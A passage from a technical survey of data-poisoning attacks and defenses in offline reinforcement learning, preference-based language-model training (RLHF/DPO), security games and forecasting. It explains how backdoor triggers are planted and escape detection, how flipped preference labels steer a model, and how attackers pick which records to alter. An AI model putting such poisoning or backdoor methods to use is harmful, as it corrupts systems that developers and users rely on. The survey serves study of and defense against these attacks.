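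When direct attacks on decision-focused learners worked, they could do more damage than attacks on two-stage learners. They did so on average in the portfolio problem, and the matching problem showed the same tendency. Kinsey attributes most of the difference to the decision-focused learners' better performance on clean data, which meant they had more performance to lose. An attacker can also avoid the difficult search for a direct attack by computing the attack on a two-stage copy.

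Searches also miss strong attacks on much simpler models. Jagielski and colleagues tried a crude method that draws forged records from a distribution resembling the real data and pushes their values to the extremes. It runs in a fraction of a second and usually does somewhat less damage than the gradient search, but on one loan model it did 11 percent more. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, used the same health and housing data and changed the order in which the search adjusts the forged records. This raised the error by up to 7.8 percent over an earlier method on the housing data, but by less than 1 percent on the health data. Their solver could find the provably worst attack only in toy problems with a single forged record and at most four features.

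Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, measured how far the attacks found by a search might fall short of the worst possible attack. On seven of their eight datasets, a quick local search took less than a second on average, and across all eight it reduced accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. They then gave a global solver an hour to look for the worst possible attack and to prove an upper limit on the loss any attack could cause. The solver did not prove in any of the 128 runs that its attack was the worst possible. Even with their improved formulation, the proven limit was between 4.2 and 78.3 percent above the loss from the strongest attack found. A claim of robustness needs such an upper limit, since a search can only show that at least a certain amount of damage is possible. Their model is a plain classifier,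 and adding a decision problem on top of it would make these limits harder to prove.

### Records distorted by behavior

An attacker who cannot edit the records may still be able to influence what goes into them. In a *security game*, a defender spreads a few guards over many targets, and attackers who know how well each target is covered choose where to strike. Park rangers and poachers are a standard example. To plan patrols, the rangers estimate from past attacks how carefully poachers choose their targets. A common model, *quantal response*, gives the probability of an attack on target i as

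qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the poacher's expected gain there. With λ = 0 poachers choose at random, and the larger λ is, the more reliably they pick the best target.

Kinsey considers a group of honest poachers, who follow this model, and one clever poacher who knows that the rangers are learning. The clever poacher misleads the rangers while they learn, then exploits the patrol plan they adopt. Every recorded attack really took place, so an audit of the records would find nothing wrong. He stops pretending once the plan is fixed, so the case also involves label drift.

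Suppose two sites have expected gains of 1 and 0, and the honest poachers have λ = 2. About 88 percent of their attacks, or 44 out of 50, then hit the richer site. If the clever poacher adds ten attacks on the poorer site, the rangers see 44 out of 60 attacks, or 73 percent, hit the richer site, and they estimate λ at about 1. They then expect poachers to be less selective than the honest poachers are.

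In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied defenders who try to learn an attacker's payoffs by watching his responses. They found that an untruthful attacker normally drives such a defender to the *maximin strategy*, the plan with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have computed that plan without learning anything about the attacker. They also developed policies that account for this manipulation, which significantly improved the defender's results.

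Kinsey responds by working backward from the distorted estimate. If the rangers know that ten of the 60 attacks may be deceptive, then between 34 and 44 of the 50 honest attacks hit the richer site, so the true λ is between about 0.75 and 2. Kinsey narrows this range by assuming that the clever poacher chooses the deception that benefits him most. The rangers can then compute, for any candidate value of λ, what he would have made them learn. The learned value never falls as the true one rises, so the true values that fit the rangers' estimate form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends. When there are few attacks, chance also affects the estimate, so the method repeats the search with several simulated random draws and keeps the smallest interval that covers all the results.

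The rangers then choose the patrol plan with the best worst case over this interval, assuming that the clever poacher will strike wherever he gains most. Kinsey tested this on computer-generated games, using at least 200 for each result. When the defender ignored the deception, its payoff fell steeply as the share of deceptive attacks grew. With the correction, the payoff fell much more slowly and the clever attacker gained less. The search for the interval was slow, reaching a 100-minute limit in games of moderate size.

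The method assumes that the rangers know the poachers' payoffs and the share of attacks that are deceptive. It also assumes that the clever poacher thinks the rangers are naive. If he expects them to correct for his deception, he may choose a different one, and the true λ could then fall outside the narrowed interval. The wider interval comes from the counts alone, so it does not depend on his motives, but planning for it makes the patrols more cautious.

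## Altered training records in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the value of an action includes the value of the states it leads to. One incorrectly recorded transition can therefore change what the system does many steps earlier, even in states where every record is accurate.

### How one wrong transition spreads

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *Bellman equation* expresses it through the values one step later:

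Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the expected reward and P is the probability of each next state s′. The sum runs over the next states, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The learner estimates R and P from the recorded transitions. It then starts with a rough guess of Q and repeatedly recomputes the left side from the right. Each recomputation is a *Bellman backup*, and it carries information back one step.

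Suppose a hospital has ten records of the best action on a certain kind of Thursday, and somebody raises the reward in one of them by 10. The estimated reward for that action rises by 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of a Wednesday action that always leads to that kind of Thursday rises by 0.99. If the best actions on Monday and Tuesday always lead to such a Wednesday, Tuesday's value rises by 0.98 and Monday's by 0.97. If the Wednesday action leads to that kind of Thursday only one time in five, all three increases are a fifth as large.

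Because the Bellman optimality equation takes the maximum over actions, lowering the reward of an action that was already inferior does not change the values of earlier states. Raising that reward far enough makes the action the best one in its state, and the learned policy then selects earlier actions that lead to that state.

A false next state can do more direct damage than a false reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. Changing one of ten recorded rewards then moves the estimated reward by at most 0.1, but replacing one of ten next states can move the action's estimated value by up to 9.9. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies this idea to systems that learn an explicit model of their environment, by planting false transitions in the data used to fine-tune that model.

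Small reward errors add up too. Say the hospital must choose between two staffing plans and then follow its choice indefinitely. Plan A earns 0.5 a day and plan B 0.505, so their values are 50 and 50.5. Adding 0.01 to the recorded reward of every step from the choice of A onward raises A's value by

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

and the learner picks A. No error of this size can do more. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, proved that reward errors of at most d move no value by more than d/(1 − γ).

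If someone also adds 0.01 to the reward at every step under plan B, both values rise by 1 and B stays ahead. A constant shift in a never-ending task is a special case of *potential-based reward shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state and leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. In a task that can end, a constant bonus can change the ranking because it favors policies that make the episode last longer.

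Errors in recorded rewards do harm when they affect some actions differently from others. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states and two actions. Staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so staying forever is worth 10 and moving once before staying is worth 9. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards leaves staying the better action. Changing the rewards by the same amount but in different directions, subtracting 1 from the two for staying and adding 1 to the two for moving, makes the learner move forever, which actually earns nothing.

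### The smallest change that installs a chosen policy

Ma and colleagues were the first to treat the poisoning of offline reinforcement learning as an optimization problem. Their attacker picks a target policy π† and looks for the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes the learner adopt it. He leaves the states and actions alone. For a learner that keeps a table with one value per state and action, the problem is:

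Choose altered rewards r to minimize ‖r − r⁰‖, such that

R̂(s, a) = the average altered reward recorded for s and a

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′))

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a

The last condition makes the target action better than any alternative by a margin m. The target action is then the best one in every state, so its value can replace the maximum in the Bellman equation, and all the constraints become linear. A standard solver can then find the smallest change exactly, which was not possible for most of the attacks in the previous section.

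A solution always exists, however bad the target policy is. We can see this by choosing the action values first and solving the Bellman equation for the rewards. If every target action has value m and every other action has value 0, the rewards are (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the rest.

The required change depends on how much better other actions are than the target action under the clean data. Let Δ be the largest such advantage over all states, plus the margin m. In the smallest successful attack, the largest change to any single reward is between ½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ. With γ = 0.99, that is between 0.5 and 99.5 percent of Δ. The range is wide because a small change is enough if it recurs at every later step, but a change that counts only once has to be large.

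In one experiment, Ma and colleagues changed an agent's route by altering a single reward. The agent crosses a grid to a goal, losing 1 point for each ordinary cell and 10 for each penalty cell, and the best policy takes a detour around the penalty cells. The researchers added 3.27 to the reward for the action "go up" at the goal. Because the agent stays at the goal forever, it could now collect this bonus repeatedly, so the learned policy went straight to the goal through two penalty cells. The dataset held one record for each combination of state and action. With ten records of the altered action, the attacker would have had to raise one reward by 32.7 or all ten by 3.27.

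The second learner is a *linear-quadratic controller*, which assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and that the cost is quadratic. The best policy then has the form a = Ks + k, where a is the action, s is the state, K is a matrix and k is a constant vector. A simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps to drive to the point (0, 0) and stop there. Altering the recorded rewards made it stop near (0, 1) instead, almost entirely by changing k. The reward changes had a Euclidean norm (the root of the sum of squares) of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. A version of the attack that minimized the total change altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. Both figures may overstate what an attacker needs, because Ma and colleagues solved a stricter problem that is easier to compute.

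This attacker knows the whole dataset and exactly how the learner uses it. The learner treats its estimates as exact and follows the policy that is best according to them. Most newer offline learners are more cautious.

### Learners that stay close to the data

A policy learned offline may choose an action that hardly appears in the records because they contain nothing to correct an overestimate of its value. Newer methods are therefore *pessimistic*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that the data do not contain, TD3+BC penalizes departures from the recorded actions, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating values for unseen actions.

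Pessimism can protect a learner even from completely wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a pessimistic learner to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot after either setting every reward to zero, drawing rewards at random or reversing their signs. The resulting policies were often much better than the one that collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. Li and colleagues found the same effect with several learners on dozens of datasets.

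Their explanation is that a pessimistic learner in effect maximizes the recorded reward under the constraint that it stays within the data in the long run. In one example, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent at the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about steps it has no records of, so it prefers long trajectories, and these end at the key. It reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a learner that only imitated the data failed.

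The protection depends on *coverage*, meaning how fully the dataset includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If the data contain little besides good behavior, staying within them is enough to behave well. Broader data allow a better policy when the rewards are right, but also allow more bad policies when the rewards are wrong. The bias can also favor bad behavior, in which case even correct rewards may not produce a good policy.

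In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) designed an attack on pessimistic learners. The attacker has the dataset but does not know which learning method will use it, and assumes only that the learner will find nearly the best policy that the data support. The attacker trains one policy on reversed rewards, which yields about the worst policy that the data support, and several others that perform well. The attacker then raises the rewards of recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's choices and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the good policies' choices.

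Xu and colleagues compared this with reversing the sign of a random 30 percent of the rewards, and gave both attacks the same budget. The scores below use the scale of the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert level. The "replay" datasets contain everything an agent experienced while learning, so they are the most varied.

| Robot and data | Learner | True rewards | 30% reversed at random | Targeted attack | All reversed |
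|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, one medium policy | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

In five of the six cases, random reversal did little damage and the targeted attack did more. In the sixth, random reversal did slightly more damage than the targeted attack. Two attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning each did more damage than their own in one case, and one of them lowered the result on Half-Cheetah with replay data to 1.7. The table therefore does not establish an upper limit on the damage possible within the budget.

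The last column fits Li and colleagues' account. With every reward reversed, CQL still scored 67.7 on the data from a single medium policy, but its score fell to about zero on all three replay datasets. The robots and learners also differ between rows, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap is very large. A learner's good score on narrow data with corrupted rewards may therefore reflect the data more than the learner. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check of how much of a benchmark score comes from the data alone.

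### Concentrating changes on surprising transitions

Some transitions matter more to the learner than others, and an attacker with a fixed budget would want to find them. The *temporal-difference error* measures how much a transition disagrees with the learner's current values:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the attacker should alter each record in proportion to |δ|, the size of its temporal-difference error. They start from the influence function, −H⁻¹∇ℓ. The loss for one transition is ½δ², and its gradient is −δ∇Q(s, a) if the learner treats the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) as fixed. The influence of the transition is then δH⁻¹∇Q(s, a). Qiu and colleagues drop the inverse Hessian H⁻¹, which takes too much computation for a large network, and assume that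 the length of ∇Q varies little between records, so they can use |δ| to measure influence.

The attacker now chooses eᵢ, the size of the change to record i, to maximize Σ|δᵢ|eᵢ while keeping Σeᵢ² within a budget, where δᵢ is the record's error. The best choice is to make eᵢ proportional to |δᵢ|. For two records with errors of 3 and 1 and a budget of 10, changes of 3 and 1 give a total of 10, while two equal changes give about 8.9.

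Dropping the Hessian ignores how strongly the other records constrain the estimated value. In a plain table of values, deleting a transition moves the value of its state and action by roughly δ/n, where δ is the transition's error and n is the number of records of that pair. Deleting a transition with an error of 10 among a thousand records of the same pair therefore moves the value by about 0.01, while deleting one with an error of 1 among five moves it by at least 0.2. Ranking by |δ| alone would put the first far ahead of the second. Treating the target as fixed also ignores how the change spreads to the values of earlier states.

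Another gap in the argument is that the influence function describes the effect of changing a record's weight, but this attack changes the record's contents. Adding η to a reward changes the gradient by −η∇Q(s, a), regardless of the original δ. So, at least for reward changes, the derivation gives no reason to prefer transitions with large errors.

The experiments are better evidence than the derivation. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, CQL earned an average return of 3,718 with clean data. In the first of seven budget settings, random noise lowered this to 3,152. Changes in a harmful direction to randomly chosen transitions lowered it to 2,129. Equal changes to the transitions with the largest errors lowered it to 929, and making the changes proportional to the error lowered it to 681. Most of the added damage came from choosing the direction and the transitions, and less from the exact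 allocation. IQL lost much less, falling from 1,779 to 1,197 in the same setting.

Qiu and colleagues write that proportional changes did the most damage in every configuration, but in one setting they report, equal changes brought CQL down to 859 and proportional changes only to 924. They also claim that the attack evades statistical and spectral detection methods, but report no test of this.

### Removing rare sequences

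An attacker can also target the range of situations a dataset covers. A driving dataset may contain hours of straight road but only a few sharp turns, and a policy that never learns to turn will crash even if it drives well on straight road.

Differences between a good policy and the policy that gathered the data compound over several steps. If the good policy chooses each action at most C times as often, a sequence of l actions can be up to Cˡ times as common under the good policy as in the data. If C is 2, a five-step maneuver can be 32 times rarer in the data than under the good policy. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put this ratio into a standard bound on the learner's value error, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The actual error may be smaller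 than the bound. The ratio also covers only sequences that still occur in the data, so it misses any that have disappeared completely.

The attack groups similar states and actions into a small number of classes and describes each stretch of a trajectory by the classes it passes through. It then finds the rarest patterns and slightly changes their records to resemble common ones. Zhou and colleagues mostly limited each change to 5 percent of the original values. Altering 1 percent of the data this way cut the average return by 83 percent across four tasks and four learners. Grouping the records by features from a network the attacker had trained on clean data increased the loss to 90 percent. An attacker with access to only 1 percent of the dataset still cut the return of CQL on Walker2d by 70 percent.

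These effects are very large for such small changes, and missing coverage probably does not explain all of them. Deleting the rare sequences also removes that coverage, yet it did less damage than disguising them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the disguised records also distort what is learned about common behavior. A learner that only imitates recorded actions lost about as much as the others, so the damage does not require Bellman backups. Learning from longer stretches of experience did increase the damage. When CQL used the rewards of five successive steps in each update instead of one, its loss on Walker2d rose from 86 to 91 percent.

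### Changes that act only when a cue appears

All the attacks described so far lower the policy's performance in ordinary use, so a trial run would reveal the damage. A *backdoor* can escape detection in such a trial because the system behaves normally until it observes a particular cue, the *trigger*.

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors by altering only the dataset. They first trained an agent to earn as little reward as possible and used it to identify the worst action in each state. They then replaced 10 percent of the records with false ones that combined a trigger, that worst action and a high reward. Lowering the rewards of good actions would not have been enough, because it discourages those actions without steering the learner toward a bad one. For three walking and hopping robots, the trigger was a set of ordinary values in three velocity readings. For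 a simulated car, it was a white patch covering less than 1 percent of the camera image.

Gong and colleagues trained nine kinds of learner on the altered data. Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4 percent on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, performance fell by 63.2, 53.9 and 64.7 percent for the three robots and by 47.4 percent for the car. When the trigger appeared for 20 separate steps spread over a 1,000-step episode, the robots' performance fell by only 28.3, 12.9 and 14.9 percent, presumably because a robot can recover from a single bad step but not from a long run of them.

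Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. With the trigger present, performance changed by 3.4, 8.1, −0.9 and 1.2 percent in the four tasks. This makes sense, because clean records do not contain the trigger and so cannot correct what the network learned about it. Detection gave mixed results. One method searches the network's internal responses for a separate cluster of suspicious inputs. In the driving task, it found every poisoned record without a false alarm for one of the nine learners but found no poisoned records for three others, and it mostly failed in the robot tasks.

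A pessimistic learner should in principle resist false records whose actions lie far from the rest of the data. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get around this. The trigger sets one reading to a high but normal value and leaves the readings that usually rise with it unchanged, so that only the combination is odd. The attack also makes small changes to the recorded actions in the transitions with the largest temporal-difference errors. The paper reports that altering 5 percent of the data is enough for the attack to work. The older attack also harmed pessimistic learners. CQL's performance fell by an average of 49.5 percent when the trigger appeared for 20 steps, compared with 59.9 percent for plain imitation.

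### Flipped preferences

In many applications, nobody can write down a numerical reward. Developers of language models instead collect *preference records*, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one a person preferred. Training on a fixed set of these records is called offline reinforcement learning from human feedback. The simplest way to poison the records is to flip their labels.

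Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study this for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They assume a *log-linear* policy, in which fixed features describe each response and the policy learns only a weight for each feature. Let v be the difference between the features of the two responses, β a constant of the method, and p the probability that the current policy assigns to the first response being the preferred one. If the label favors the first response, the record contributes −β(1 − p)v to the gradient of the loss. If it favors the second, the record contributes βpv. The difference is

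βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv

Since p cancels, flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The attacker can therefore easily predict the effect of many flips by adding up the vectors.

To make the learner settle on a target policy, the flips must cancel the clean loss's gradient g† at that policy. Yang and colleagues assume features of length at most 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so collecting twice as many of the same kind roughly doubles both g† and the minimum number of flips. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite similarly found that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset.

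An attacker who can set rewards freely can install any policy in a tabular learner, but one who can only flip labels may not be able to reach his target at all. He has to work with the comparisons in the file, and their vectors may not add up to what he needs. Ten vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 10 if they all point the same way. If the cosine of the angle between any two of them is at most 0.1 in absolute value, their combined length is at most

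√(10 + 0.1 × 10 × 9) ≈ 4.4

If g† is longer than that, no ten flips can produce the target policy exactly. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which holds for every search method. Varied comparisons therefore offer some protection. Even a target within the limit may be impossible to produce exactly, and deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general.

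Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They built the target policy by flipping seven of the labels (14 percent), so a solution was certain to exist. Both methods found those seven flips. After retraining, the policy was a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target. The test shows that an attacker can find such a set of flips when one exists, but not how many flips an arbitrary target would take.

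Fully training a language model also changes its features. Each flip then shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the network's current state. The attacker can therefore no longer add up fixed vectors, and the minimum number of flips calculated from those vectors no longer applies.

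## Altered records read at decision time

A model trained on accurate records can still choose badly if the records it reads at decision time are wrong. These attacks are easier than those in the last two sections because the model stays fixed, so an attacker can see what an alteration does without retraining the model. If the model is linear, the attacker can often compute the best alteration exactly.

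### Forecasts from recent history

Many forecasting models predict a series from its own recent values. In an *autoregressive* model of order two, the next value is θ₁ times the latest value plus θ₂ times the one before. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as if it were a recorded value. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, give an example with θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6, where Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2:

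Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1

Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

Recording Tuesday's value as 3 raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.5 but lowers Thursday's by 0.35 and Friday's by 0.475. Recording Monday's value as 2 lowers the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday and raises Friday's by 0.21. In a linear model these effects add up, so an attacker who wants a high forecast for Friday and can change each value by at most 1 raises Monday's value and lowers Tuesday's, which brings the forecast to −0.055. An attacker who can only raise values leaves Tuesday's unchanged and gets −0.53. A single wrong count could cause a hospital that planned its beds this way to order too many for one day and too few for the next.

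The attacker controls only two numbers in this example, and the model makes three forecasts from them, so he cannot choose all three freely. If the first two forecasts are 1 and 10, the third is always 4.4. The effect of an alteration also fades over time if the model is stable, as practitioners usually require. In the example, the effect swings between positive and negative and shrinks by about 23 percent a day on average.

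Alfeld and colleagues write the attack as a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The program minimizes the weighted squared distance between the forecasts and the attacker's target, within limits that depend on his access to the records. Someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can add fake visits to a website's daily count but cannot remove real ones. A paper mill that wants to mislead a forecaster of electricity demand can run heaters or cut production. The mill uses that electricity, so the records are accurate, as they were with the clever poacher.

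In a test on US natural gas prices from 2014, two attackers could each add a total of 0.1 to the five most recent prices. One wanted the ten-day forecast to peak at 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and came close on both. The other wanted two dips of the same size. He largely achieved the second dip but fell well short on the first because he could only raise the recorded prices.

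Keeping the model secret is a weak defense. In the weekday example, anyone who sees the three forecasts and knows Tuesday's value and the model's order can solve for both coefficients. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) extends the attack to nonlinear models and to attackers who must first estimate the model from data.

### Decision-focused models with altered features

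Decision-focused learning trains the predictor on the quality of its decisions, so it might seem to offer some protection. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten such methods with a two-stage learner. The attacks left the training data alone and altered the features that the finished models read from test records. They moved each feature by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raised a chosen loss J:

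altered z = z + ε · sign(∇J)

One attack used the prediction error as J and the other used the regret. Regret provides almost no useful gradient, so the second attack replaced it with the smooth substitute that each method had used in training.

In one of the three test problems, the models predicted electricity prices for 48 half-hour periods and chose the most valuable set of periods within a fixed capacity. The methods ranked in nearly opposite orders under the two attacks. Those with the lowest regret on clean inputs held up best when the attack aimed at prediction error and worst when it aimed at regret. SPO ("smart predict-then-optimize") did well under the first attack and poorly under the second. In the other two problems, choosing a portfolio and finding the shortest path across a map, all the methods held up fairly well under both attacks, and their predictions were much closer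 to the true values than in the electricity problem.

Farhat concludes that a model is robust when it makes good decisions from predictions that are also accurate. That is plausible, since a predictor trained only on decisions can predict costs far from the true ones and still pick the right action on clean inputs. But the evidence is a pattern across three problems, and Farhat measured robustness by how little a model's results changed, which favors models whose results were already poor. The regret attack also depended on each method's own substitute gradient, so a method with a poor gradient may have faced only a weak attack. The two-stage learner had no substitute gradient and faced only the attack on prediction error, so its good result on the electricity problem is incomplete evidence of robustness.

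### Training against altered inputs

The usual defense is *adversarial training*. For each training record, the procedure first searches for the most harmful alteration within a budget, and then updates the model on the altered version:

minimize over θ: Σ max over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ)

*E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2024) applied this to a forecaster and an optimizer together, so that L is the final cost of the decision. The system predicts electricity demand from the weather and sets the output of each power station. When the actual demand is known, a second optimization corrects any mismatch at a high price. The optimizer also reads data on how easily each transmission line carries power. These data don't pass through the forecaster, so even a perfect forecast would not protect the decision from errors in them.

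The table gives the average cost on a small test grid. The weather features range from 0 to 1. The attacks could shift each feature by up to 0.03 and each line's figure by up to 15 percent. Training for the last row used an equal mix of altered and unaltered records.

| Training | No alteration | Weather altered | Line data altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused | 201.6 | 1,792.1 | 3,468.4 | 5,214.4 |
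| Against altered weather, for accuracy | 437.0 | 1,125.5 | 3,881.6 | 4,624.0 |
| Against altered weather, for cost | 239.4 | 1,022.1 | 3,220.6 | 4,507.0 |
| Against altered line data, for cost | 214.0 | 1,434.5 | 453.2 | 1,502.0 |
| Against both, for cost | 239.2 | 977.6 | 508.3 | 1,053.7 |

Making the forecast robust, without regard to cost, more than doubled the cost on clean data and gave no protection against altered line data. Training against both kinds of alteration raised the clean cost by 19 percent and cut the cost under the combined attack by about 80 percent, but that attack still made the decisions more than four times as expensive as they were on clean data. Random errors did much less harm than deliberate ones. With random changes of up to 15 percent in the line data, the ordinary system's cost rose to 655.5, compared with 3,468.4 under attack.

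The attacks in the table come from a gradient search, so they may not be the worst possible. For 15 records, Xu and colleagues found the exact worst alteration of the weather features by writing both the neural network and the optimizer as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. The exact attacks led to higher costs than those found by a 30-step gradient search, so the weather column probably understates the worst case. Adversarial training reduced the exact worst-case cost too. The exact method does not cover the line data, because the altered number multiplies a decision variable, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

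Adversarial training is also slow. With seven search steps per update, it solves the optimization problems eight times as often as ordinary training does. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this extra work by using each gradient twice, once to improve the attack and once to update the model.

### A loss that allows for feature errors

A designer can instead build the caution into the optimizer. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) does this for a linear model ĉ = Bx. A feature error δ shifts the predicted costs by Bδ. That shift depends on B, which the model is still learning, so the training problem is hard to solve. The paper therefore replaces Bδ with a cost shift that does not depend on B and has length at most λ. The replacement is accurate if B roughly preserves lengths, which need not hold when a model maps five features to thirty costs.

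The optimizer now picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost. The worst shift points in the same direction as the action, so with ordinary lengths the problem becomes

minimize over a: ĉᵀa + λ‖a‖

Suppose the delivery firm, with forecasts of 20 minutes for route A and 21 for route B, can split its trips between them. With λ = 2, it sends 69 percent along A, and the average trip takes 20.31 minutes, compared with 20 if every trip used A. On a day when the faulty sensor raises the forecast for A to 21.5, the firm still sends 41 percent along A. The average trip then takes 20.59 minutes, whereas a firm that did not hedge would send everything along B and take 21. In this example, hedging shortens the average trip over time only if the sensor is wrong on more than about 43 percent of days.

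The paper's loss for training B is the true cost of the hedged action chosen with ĉ minus the true cost of a_R(c), the hedged action the same optimizer would choose if it knew c. This standard is milder than regret because the loss is zero when the firm's forecasts are exactly right, even though the hedged plan is still 0.31 minutes slower than the best one.

The loss is not convex, so the paper trains on an upper bound called SPrO+. Write â for the hedged action under ĉ. Adding and subtracting its penalized predicted cost splits the loss into three parts:

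(c − ĉ)ᵀâ − λ‖â‖, plus ĉᵀâ + λ‖â‖, minus cᵀa_R(c)

The first part is at most its maximum over all available actions. The second is the lowest penalized cost that any action achieves under ĉ, so it is at most the penalized cost of a_R(c). Substituting both limits gives

max over a of [(c − ĉ)ᵀa − λ‖a‖] + ĉᵀa_R(c) + λ‖a_R(c)‖ − cᵀa_R(c)

This is convex in ĉ, so a standard solver can find the best B. With λ = 0 it is the same as SPO+, the usual convex substitute for regret. The paper's own formula takes the maximum only over the hedged actions for ĉ and is not convex in general. For example, with λ = 0 and the two routes, it jumps from 0 to 1 as the forecast for A passes 21 minutes. The convex program the paper derives for the solver corresponds to the maximum over all actions.

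Caunhye and colleagues give conditions under which SPrO+ is lower than SPO+. The first applies to a single decision. It requires that the prediction error is at most λ, that no prediction is longer than some limit Ĉ, and that

λ ≤ (cᵀa⋆ − Ĉ‖a_R(c)‖) / (‖a⋆‖ + ‖a_R(c)‖)

where a⋆ is the truly best action. These requirements contradict one another. The best action costs no more than the hedged one, and the hedged one costs at most ‖c‖ · ‖a_R(c)‖, so the numerator is at most (‖c‖ − Ĉ)‖a_R(c)‖. The hedged action is never longer than the best one, so the whole fraction is at most half of ‖c‖ − Ĉ. That difference is at most the prediction error, which is at most λ. The condition therefore demands that λ be no more than half of itself, which no positive number satisfies.

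The second condition applies when hedged actions based on predictions are longer, on average, than those based on the true costs. SPrO+ then has the lower average with a probability that rises with λ and falls with the number of decision variables. The paper does not specify a constant in the formula, so a user cannot calculate this probability. A lower SPrO+ value also does not guarantee better decisions, because the two losses use different benchmarks.

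The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which do measure ordinary regret. Caunhye and colleagues simulated a network with 30 links, trained on 100 clean records, and tested on 100 sets of corrupted features. They drew each corrupted reading from a range of zero to six times the true value. The average regret was 10.3 with SPrO+ and 32.5 with SPO+. On a network with 60 links, it was 7.8 with SPrO+ and 28.6 with SPO+. A third method, which made the predictions pessimistic and left the optimizer unchanged, did worse than both on the smaller network.

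The gap is large, but the simulation favors any method that relies little on the features. According to the paper's formula, each record's true costs vary around a value set by the average features, not the record's own, so the features contain no information about how costs differ between records. A model that ignored the features would do just as well on clean data and would be unaffected by errors in them, but the paper does not include one for comparison. The results provide little evidence about a hospital or delivery firm that needs its features to make good decisions.

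### Models that learn from the history they read

In all these systems, the records read at decision time describe the current situation, and what the model has learned stays in its parameters. Some newer models also learn at decision time. The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) reads past transitions, followed by the current state, and outputs an action. Its designers train it on many tasks, supplying recorded transitions and the best action for a given state in each, and the model learns to predict that action from the transitions.

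An *in-context* reinforcement learning model keeps its weights fixed after training. It starts a new task with an empty history, adds each step to it, and chooses better actions as the history grows. An attacker who alters the rewards in the history can therefore mislead the model as if he had poisoned its training data. Unlike the backdoors in the previous section, this attack doesn't require planting anything during training.

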